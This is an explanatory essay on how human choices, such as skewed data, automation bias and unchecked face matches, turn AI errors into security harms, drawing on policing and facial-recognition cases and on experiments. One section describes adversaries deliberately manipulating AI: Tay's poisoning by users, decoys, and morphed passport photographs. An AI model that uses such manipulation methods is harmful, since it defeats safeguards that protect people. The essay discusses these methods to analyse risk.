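# How Human Bias and Error Turn AI Failures into Security Disasters

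## The chain from an AI error to a security disaster

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that infer from their input what to predict, recommend or do. Most of their mistakes do little harm. In eastern China, an automated traffic camera mistook a driver scratching his face for one holding a phone, and he received a ticket. The city's traffic authority cancelled it after he complained. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) includes this case among many others.

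Some AI errors lead to serious harm, such as a wrongful prosecution, a break-in at another company or a strike on the wrong building. How much harm an error causes often depends on what people did before and after it. People choose the data, decide how many cases the system will handle, check its output or accept it unchecked, and then correct a wrong decision or defend it. Amplification is the process by which such human choices or errors make an AI error more harmful than it would be on its own.

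Chanda and Banerjee also describe a minor accident in Las Vegas that involved several links of the chain. A driverless shuttle bus stopped when a delivery truck reversed across its path, but it left too little room and did not sound its horn. The truck driver had seen the shuttle, assumed it would stop at a sensible distance, and turned away to watch a pedestrian. An operator on board could have moved the shuttle or used the horn, but company policy was to lock the manual controller in a storage compartment during rides. The truck clipped the shuttle's fender. The accident depended on a gap in the software, the truck driver's misplaced trust and a company rule, and none of these faults is specific to shuttle buses.

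### What "bias" and "error" mean

Writers on AI use "bias" to mean both a skew in data or outputs and a habit of human thought, and they use "error" for almost anything that goes wrong. These meanings need separating because their remedies differ.

A skew, or bias, is a distortion that consistently goes in the same direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with random error, which can throw off any single result but balances out on average. Averaging repeated readings from a kitchen scale would reduce random error, but not a skew that makes every reading 20 grams too heavy. Skew can arise without prejudice, either from a sample that does not represent the population or from institutions whose ordinary rules favour some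 groups and whose records reflect this.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in a person's judgement, usually caused by a mental shortcut that works well most of the time. Confirmation bias, for example, is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of such a bias does not give a person control over it, so a safeguard that only tells reviewers to be careful is likely to be weak.

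People also make slips. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), the psychologist James Reason distinguishes slips, where a person intends the right action but does something else, from lapses of memory and from mistakes, where the plan was wrong. A doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. *Micro-Behavioral Accidental Click Detection System for Preventing Slip-Based Human Error* classifies an accidental click on a phishing link as a slip and forgetting to close a firewall port as a lapse.

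Software can blur the line between error and bias. A doctor's misplaced decimal point harms one patient, but the same mistake in a dosing program's code would affect every patient whose dose the program calculates. To anyone looking only at the outputs, the error would look like a bias.

Reason also argues that how badly an error turns out depends far more on its circumstances than on its psychology. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassed, while an operator who mishandled a control at Chernobyl in 1986 made an error that was necessary, though not sufficient, for a nuclear disaster. The error behind a terrible outcome is often commonplace, although managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume it must have been a huge one. It is therefore more useful to examine the circumstances in which the error occurred.

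### Security, and what counts as a catastrophe

Security means different things for citizens, organisations and states. For a citizen, it means protection from injury, wrongful arrest, and the loss of livelihood or rights. For an organisation, it means controlling its own computers, data and money and being able to keep working. For a state, it means working infrastructure, an effective defence, and no accidental war. Harm can spread from one level to the next. A password stolen from a water company is at first a problem for the company, but if the theft leads to the water being cut off, it also harms citizens and the state.

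The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, draws similar lines. Its explainer *Name it to tame it* classifies harm by whether it affects individuals, organisations, societies or the environment, and by whether it is local, national or international. Another OECD paper, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), defines levels of severity. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" means the definition includes harm that occurs through human actions. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed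 its capacity to cope using its own resources.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which governs developers of the most capable models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, at least for property damage, the loss must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things.

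Requiring a single incident would exclude many serious harms. A government that wrongly accuses thousands of families of fraud, one letter at a time, causes no single incident. Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. Since amplification often works by accumulation, "catastrophic" should cover harm that exceeds California's thresholds, whether in one event or many, as well as harm that overwhelms a society's ability to cope.

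### The RAND publications of 2017

Osonde Osoba and William Welser, researchers at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, discuss this question in two publications. In a 2017 interview with Education Week, Osoba said researchers had long dismissed bias as something engineers didn't need to worry about. He said this was tolerable for commercial toys, but not once governments began applying algorithms to public policy.

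*An Intelligence in Our Image* (Osoba and Welser, 2017) contrasts an error in a dating service's algorithm, which may lead to a bad date, with errors in electrical grids, defence systems or financial markets, which could endanger security worldwide. Its example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while automated trading programs bought and sold. It traces the danger to an algorithm's "data diet" (a system that learns from skewed data will reproduce the skew), to opaque calculations, and to an aura of objectivity that discourages people from questioning the result.

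Their most detailed demonstration is a simulation of policing. In it, two groups commit crimes at the same rate, and a "vigilance" setting determines how likely the police are to detect a crime in each group. After each round, the program raises vigilance where the records show more enforcement. Over 20 rounds, the enforcement rates drift far apart, so one group appears more criminal in the records. The same rule would be sensible for choosing where to drill for oil. The simulation shows that a reasonable-looking procedure can go wrong, but not how often real police systems do.

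*An Intelligence in Our Image* makes its security claim in a few sentences of the introduction, and nearly all its cases concern courts, credit, advertising and policing. *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work*, which RAND published in December 2017, makes security a central topic. The researchers ran a structured exercise with experts, and its security portion covered cybersecurity as well as criminal and civil justice. Such an exercise can provide informed judgements about what could go wrong, but not how often it would. The experts were also judging the AI of 2017, before today's general-purpose agents existed.

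### Expected harm

A short formula puts the links of the chain in order:

expected harm = N × e × m × h

| Factor | Meaning | How people can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of decisions | using one system for more cases |
| e | error rate: the share of decisions that are wrong | supplying wrong or outdated data |
| m | miss rate: the share of errors that human reviewers fail to catch | trusting the output, or reviewing too fast |
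| h | average harm per missed error | giving the system more power, or refusing to correct it |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day (N) and 1% of them are wrong (e). If reviewers miss 80% of those 10 errors (m), 8 harmful errors a day get through. Multiplying that count by the severity of each error (h) gives the daily harm, measured in injuries, money or another unit. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of probability and severity. Here, e × m is the probability that any one decision is a harmful error that reviewers miss, and h is the severity.

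With 100,000 decisions a day, the same error and miss rates yield 800 harmful errors. A more accurate system may bring no benefit if reviewers come to trust it and miss more of its errors. If engineers halve the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but reviewers miss 80% of errors instead of 40%, the same number gets through. The formula also applies to an office without AI, so 8 harmful errors a day might still be fewer than when clerks did the work. Osoba and Welser acknowledge that human decisions suffer from comparable biases.

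A detection system can raise a false positive, which is an alarm or match where there is nothing to find, or it can fail to flag a real threat. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among all the cases examined. When the target is very rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

The miss rate matters most for a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends a decision to the person who formally makes it. That person can make a commission error by acting on the machine's wrong advice, or an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. (Chanda and Banerjee use the same two terms for faults in a system's design, development and deployment.) Experiments in several professions have found that automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its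 accuracy warrants, makes both errors more likely. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or better than the alternative. The formula leaves out the harm this causes, because the machine in that case made no error.

The formula's main weakness is that it gives only an average. The worst cases depend on errors occurring together, which an average doesn't show. If the 8 harmful errors a day in the earlier example occur independently, the daily count will nearly always stay between 2 and 16, and a day with 20 or more will come about once a decade. But if all the errors share one cause, it could be that nothing goes wrong on 124 days out of 125, and on the remaining day all 1,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers catch none of them. The average would still be 8. An organisation that can repair 8 wrong decisions every day may be unable to cope with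 1,000 at once, and the OECD's definition of a disaster depends on that capacity to cope.

A single figure for e also conceals who bears the harm, because it can differ greatly from the error rate for a particular group. RAND's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018), a commentary by Osoba, cites research on commercial facial-recognition systems with an error rate below 1% for light-skinned men and almost 35% for dark-skinned women.

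### What algorithms may change

People made errors in bulk long before computers, and bureaucracies defended those errors. If AI makes disasters more likely, the cause should be some feature that paper files and human clerks lack. Five possible features recur in the literature, and each needs to be tested against cases.

The simplest way an AI error can grow into a disaster is through the volume of decisions it affects. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, points out that a single AI with a single objective can affect human decisions worldwide, and that choices that look harmless individually can add up to harm at scale. Volume also multiplies correct decisions, so the claim that it turns errors into disasters needs evidence that checking and correction don't keep up with the number of decisions.

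The faster an AI error spreads, the less time people have to correct it. Schwartz and colleagues argue that AI can spread discrimination far faster and more widely than the older practices of biased people and institutions. The danger is greatest in tightly coupled systems, where one event triggers the next too quickly for people to step in. The Flash Crash is the usual example.

Copies of one AI model all have the same blind spots, unlike human clerks, whose blind spots differ. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, they make the same errors, a problem called algorithmic monoculture. This can produce a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. MITRE notes that a method for fooling one AI can often fool others. A single repair can also fix every copy, but only if someone finds the fault and admits it.

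Opacity could raise both the miss rate and the harm per error. Osoba's 2018 commentary describes engineers searching through millions of sub-decisions to learn why an algorithm reached its conclusion, sometimes without finding the cause. People whom a system had misidentified could not find out where their image was stored or who had access to it, and had no recourse. Human minds are opaque too, and Osoba and Welser favour audits that judge an algorithm by its results, much as people judge one another. An auditor can also run a program through thousands of test cases, which a human official would not tolerate.

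The newest of the five is the ability to act without a person. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software. An error by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody follows its advice. When nobody reviews an agent's actions beforehand, m equals 1, and the size of the harm from an error depends on what the agent's owners have allowed it to access.

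## How human choices put errors into a system

Most current AI systems learn patterns from examples, so faults in the examples can raise the error rate, e. People introduce these faults when they collect and label data, choose what to measure, and fail to update old records. They can also raise e by using an accurate system on cases unlike those in its tests.

### Where errors enter the data

Developers who train a facial-recognition system mostly on photographs of one population may cause it to confuse members of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests such systems. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, too few training images of a group can lead to more false matches among its members. Osoba and Welser explain that estimates from few examples tend to have larger errors, so a system that is accurate overall can still do badly on a small group.

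Someone also has to label the examples. Police officers do this when they classify an incident, and prejudice can lead them to make it look more or less serious than it was. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded the crime-forecasting company PredPol, simulated this mislabelling by adding crimes to a real dataset or removing them, in steps from 2% to 20%. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that added crimes noticeably shifted the forecasting model's estimates once they reached 10%, while removals had to be substantial to have a noticeable effect. The model could therefore tolerate a small amount of mislabelling.

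Designers often can't measure what they care about, so they measure a stand-in, called a proxy. Arrests are a convenient proxy for crime because police already record them, but they also depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop. Chicago's police department claimed that its algorithmic list identified likely victims of shootings, but *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study which found that being on the list correlated only with being arrested for a shooting. A city that used such a list to offer protection would often have offered it to the wrong people.

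Correct data can go out of date. In 2018, police in Hercules, California, failed to update their "hot list" of wanted number plates after a stolen rental car was recovered. A camera flagged the car as designed, and officers held the driver and his brother at gunpoint. Similar failures led to wrongful stops in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022 and Jackson Township, Ohio, in 2023. All three cases appear in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute, a law firm that is suing cities over these cameras, analysed 27 wrongful stops and attributed about a third to machine errors. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misread what the system showed. An outdated record can have far worse results, as in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

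### How a feedback loop distorts crime records

Crime records influence where police patrol, and patrols influence which crimes get recorded. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 11 recorded offences and B with 10. Every day, the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded offences and logs one more there.

| Day | Record in A | Record in B | A's share of the total |
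|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 50 | 61 | 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |

After 100 days, A appears to have 11 times as much crime as B. Every entry is true, so an auditor who checked each one would find nothing wrong. More data of the same kind would make the distortion worse, because the patrol never visits B.

The outcome depends heavily on the patrol rule. If the patrol alternated between the districts, the records would end at 61 and 60. If it chose a district at random each day, with odds in proportion to the records, the average result would be about 63 and 58. The initial imbalance would persist without growing on average, although a single run could end far from that average in either direction. Mathematicians call this random rule a Pólya urn, after a model in which each ball drawn from an urn goes back in with another of the same colour. Ensign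 and colleagues used such a model in 2018 to analyse predictive policing, the use of past crime data to forecast where crimes will occur, and proposed corrections to it.

### What studies of predictive policing found

Semsar and colleagues review a decade of this research. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated a forecasting program on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it would repeatedly send police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. Chapman and colleagues later simulated PredPol on artificial crimes spread at random. Hotspots formed within 48 simulated days, though the data contained none at the start. When the researchers removed the feedback, no hotspots appeared.

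Using victims' reports instead of arrests weakens the loop, because people can report a crime no matter where the police are, but it does not remove the sampling problem. Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crime data for Bogotá, then deleted crimes according to how often victims in each district report them. Their models predicted fewer hotspots in districts with low reporting, whatever the true level of crime.

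Critics object to the effects of patrols as well as to the forecasts. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy in poor and minority neighbourhoods, where more policing produces more arrests, which then justify more policing. The paper also cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who argues that moving police into targeted areas can let crime rise in the places they leave.

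The best evidence for the defence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles by Brantingham and colleagues. Human analysts chose the 20 places to patrol on some days, and an algorithm chose them on others. The researchers found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. Semsar and colleagues reply that the trial did not measure where police would concentrate once the algorithm had been used long enough for feedback to build up.

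Their own simulation of 300 days in Baltimore complicates both positions. It compared predictive policing with traditional hot-spot policing, in which police use simple statistics to identify high-crime areas. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it could do worse in the long run. In some versions, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. These results depend on assumptions about how patrols discover crime and cannot establish how large the loop is in a real city. But they show that police could create a similar loop without AI, so an evaluation should compare the software with the method it would replace.

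### How a police face search can return a stranger

In a police face search, software converts the face in a photograph, called the probe, into a list of numbers. It compares that list with the lists for a gallery of stored photographs, scores each comparison for similarity and ranks the results. The operator can request a fixed number of top candidates or only those scoring above a threshold.

Police have traditionally used the fixed-number setting. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the software still returns the faces most like the probe, all of which belong to other people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the false positive rate for such searches is 100%. The top match is only the most similar face in the gallery, and its score is not the probability that the two photographs show the same person. A human investigator has to rule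 out the wrong candidates.

A threshold reduces these errors, but a large gallery makes them more likely again. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N people is:

1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when the result is small

NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If the false-match rate for women is 1 in 100,000, about 18% of searches for a woman who is not in the gallery would return a stranger. If the rate for men is 1 in 10 million, only 0.8% of such searches for a man would, even though the gallery has more men. DESIblitz reports that British police search more than 19 million custody photographs. With that many photographs, even a false-match rate of one in a million would return about 19 strangers per search. Some newer algorithms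 do not compare the probe with every face in turn and can keep false matches steady as the gallery grows.

Poor images add to the problem. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), shows that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can give a high similarity score for two different people. Grother says that, with exceptions such as twins, a search will succeed every time if police use a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate. An investigator with a blurred picture of an unknown thief cannot know whether the thief is in the gallery, and the picture may be too poor for a reliable search.

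### Differences between groups

In tests from December 2025, NIST used a gallery of about 350,000 people. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. In another of NIST's examples, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high, and in a third, no group's rate was more than three times the Eastern European women's rate. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains part of the largest gap.

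These differences appear even with good photographs. Poor lighting mainly causes a different error, missed matches, which often helps a suspect. NIST generally finds more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young, with exceptions. A police force therefore needs results for the algorithm it uses, at its own threshold, rather than a general claim that facial recognition is biased or no longer biased.

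British police chiefs have had to choose such a threshold. NPL (2025), a report by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, evaluated the search tool for the national police database. At a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women), according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

UK police leaders had known since 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased. Their national council ordered forces to use a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later when forces complained of fewer leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the share of searches with potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. That drop includes false leads as well as true ones, so it does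 not measure how much useful evidence the police lost. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has since bought a new algorithm and says tests found no statistically significant bias in it.

### Wrongful arrests

The number of known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches has risen, although the counts differ. In January 2025, the Washington Post reported at least eight, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives at least nine as of March 2026. In April, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for limits on the technology, listed 14. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more.

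The rise partly reflects old cases coming to light, since one of the 14 people on the April list was in jail in 2021. Police often don't have to disclose that they used facial recognition, so the true number is probably higher. Nobody has published the total number of searches alongside these cases, so it is impossible to calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

The case of Angela Lipps shows how much depends on the people who receive a facial recognition match. In 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to steal money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition system, which returned Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. They forwarded the result to Fargo police. Fargo's police chief said at a press conference that the city's detectives wrongly assumed West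 Fargo police had also searched the surveillance pictures of the thief (MPR News, 2026).

US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody. Her lawsuit says the Fargo detective failed to check travel and financial records that placed her in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports her further claim that West Fargo police had seen the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If so, both departments had the same software error, but only Fargo's handling of it led to an arrest.

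In Kimberlee Williams's case, warnings about a facial recognition match disappeared as people passed it on. After someone made fraudulent withdrawals at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how, and told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives thought the two faces looked alike and did not check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail.

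In 2023, a facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man whom the casino had banned. The arresting officer saw Killinger's valid driving licence but speculated that an accomplice at the licensing office had helped him get it. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* also reports that a former guard at the casino described false alerts with similarity scores of 100%. The guard said up to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director said about 10% were.

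In other cases, police overlooked simpler evidence:

| Person | Police force and date of arrest | Human step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results, which would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Police disregarded the tattoos covering his arms, which the suspect lacked |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, 2022 | Police apparently did not check whether he had been in the state |
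| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Police disregarded that she was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida, 2024 | Police apparently did not check whether he had been in the city, more than 300 miles from his home |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky, 2024 | The detective allegedly relied on the match alone; Osorio had not been at the bank |
| Trevis Williams | New York City, 2025 | Police disregarded that he was 8 inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

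A witness may not be an independent check. Police often put the software's candidate in a photo line-up with other people who look less like the suspect. Like the software, the witness then tends to choose the candidate because the face resembles the culprit's. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. A detective's own comparison has a similar weakness, and Grother notes that people are much worse than algorithms at comparing unfamiliar faces.

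Written rules did not prevent these arrests. Osorio says in his complaint that Florence police policy treats a face recognition match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026 and ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

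Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though some, including Lipps, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, are white. This pattern is consistent with higher false positive rates for Black people, but the cases alone don't show how much of it comes from bias in the software, the police or the gallery. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups. Better software would reduce false matches, but a detective who skips the alibi check would still arrest some of the people it wrongly matched.

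### When an adversary chooses the errors

The errors discussed so far have been accidents. An adversary, such as a thief, a hostile army or a foreign intelligence service, can cause errors deliberately and choose where they occur, which makes the average error rate a poor guide to the danger.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong. An error would cost $100 in 990 of the cases and $1 million in the other 10. If the errors fall at random, the expected loss is about $101,000. If an adversary can steer all 10 errors to the 10 expensive cases, the loss is $10 million, about 100 times as much, although the error rate is still 1%. Multiplying average error by average harm gives the expected loss only when the two are unrelated, and an adversary tries to cause errors where they do the most harm.

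An adversary can cause errors while the system is in use by changing what it receives. A decoy, such as a dummy vehicle, is a harmless object made to look like a real target so that it draws fire or attention away from one. With facial recognition, an impostor tries to raise the similarity to someone else's photograph, while a person on a watchlist tries to lower the similarity to their own. Once a trick works, the adversary can repeat it, so a detector that misses one threat in a thousand in tests may miss every threat that uses the trick.

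The adversary may also tamper with the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Osoba and Welser write that extensive tests in controlled settings had revealed no problem, but users deliberately fed it material that led it to make offensive statements. Tay's ability to learn from new data made it useful and also let strangers change its behaviour.

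Some attacks exploit a human procedure along with the software. Grother describes the "morph", a photograph that blends two faces so that it resembles both people. If a country lets applicants supply their own photographs, one person can get a genuine passport with a morph and let the other travel on it. Passport staff may not notice the blend, and a border system may match either person to the photograph. Software trained to detect morphs made with one tool can miss those made with another, so an attacker may only need to switch tools. Comparing the passport photograph with a live one of the traveller is more reliable, but the border post has to take the live photograph.

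## Why people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

A wrong face match or a false report of a threat usually reaches a person before anyone acts on it. To catch the error, that person has to check the output, detect that it is wrong and then overrule it. The miss rate, m, therefore depends on all three steps:

m = 1 − (share checked × share detected × share overruled)

Suppose a reviewer checks 60% of a system's wrong outputs, notices the error in 70% of those, and overrules the system in 90% of the cases where they notice it. The reviewer would leave about 62% of the errors uncorrected. Checking every output would still leave 37% uncorrected.

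The wrongful arrests involved failures at different steps. The Fargo detective allegedly never checked Angela Lipps's records, while the Reno officer looked at Jason Killinger's licence but explained it away.

Both were commission errors. Omission errors can be harder to prevent because, without an alert, nobody has a reason to look. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, in 2016. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

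### Effort, attention and trust

Psychologists offer several explanations for automation bias. The simplest is that accepting a ready-made answer takes less effort than thinking. A second is divided attention, because people who expect a machine to do a task well turn to something else. A few weeks before the fatal crash, Tesla's president at the time tested Autopilot and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. He knew drivers should not use it this way.

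People may also think the machine is better than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, lists this belief among the causes of automation bias, along with overlooked signs of error and a preference for mental shortcuts. Some deference is reasonable if the machine really is better.

People may also follow a machine partly because they can share the responsibility with it if things go wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this as "moral buffering" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

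Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effort explanation with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves, without an AI, so that they could control where the errors were. Each person judged ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

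Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accurately cites the experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes more effort, but the extra effort discouraged mistaken corrections as well as good ones.

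Half the participants could win a bonus by finishing in the top 10%, but this made no consistent difference to how well they did. Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a lower opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between these people may explain part of the result.

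How many errors people missed depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of participants who missed it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled or invented number, such as two confused digits | 18% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 23% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure | 69% |

Participants could catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but they had to understand a rule to notice that it had been broken. A reviewer who doesn't understand the rules may check every output carefully and still miss most of these errors. Participants also spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so the time they took didn't indicate whether a figure was wrong.

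### Why a more reliable system can lead to more misses

People may check a good system less carefully than a poor one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of studies in which participants made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason people follow wrong advice is that they rarely find errors when they check a good system. If a system is wrong once in 10 cases, a reviewer who checks everything will find an error about every tenth time. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the reviewer may do hundreds of checks without finding one. Skipping a check will almost always turn out fine, so the reviewer learns to skip more of them.

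A more accurate system can let more errors through if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers miss 40% of its errors, so 2% of all decisions are uncaught errors. If its replacement is wrong in only 3% of cases but reviewers miss 80% of its errors, the figure rises to 2.4%. This effect is limited, because a replacement that is wrong in less than 2% of cases would let fewer errors through than the old system even if nobody checked it.

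Researchers disagree about how quickly people form such habits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. They found no meaningful effect on the next seven judgements, though three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind. They also review experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake became more reluctant to use it, even when it did better than humans overall. Someone might therefore trust a system too much for months, then too little after first seeing it fail.

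### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

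After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

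Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The estimate for people with the most background is uncertain because only 25 people in the sample answered both knowledge questions correctly.

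People could change their answers without being biased, because the advice was sometimes right and their own answers were sometimes wrong. On average, they got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. These figures therefore show how much people relied on the advice, but not whether that was too much.

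Advice from a human had a similar effect. Participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser had extensive training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To test for automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

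| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI-advice trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which people did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of all trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right and this error was impossible. About half the advice was wrong, so the 20 errors were about 8% of the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice. The predicted rate of 8.3% comes from a statistical model of those trials alone, which also adjusts for age, sex, background in AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores. This rate is closer in definition to the miss rate m, which covers only cases where the machine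 is wrong. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

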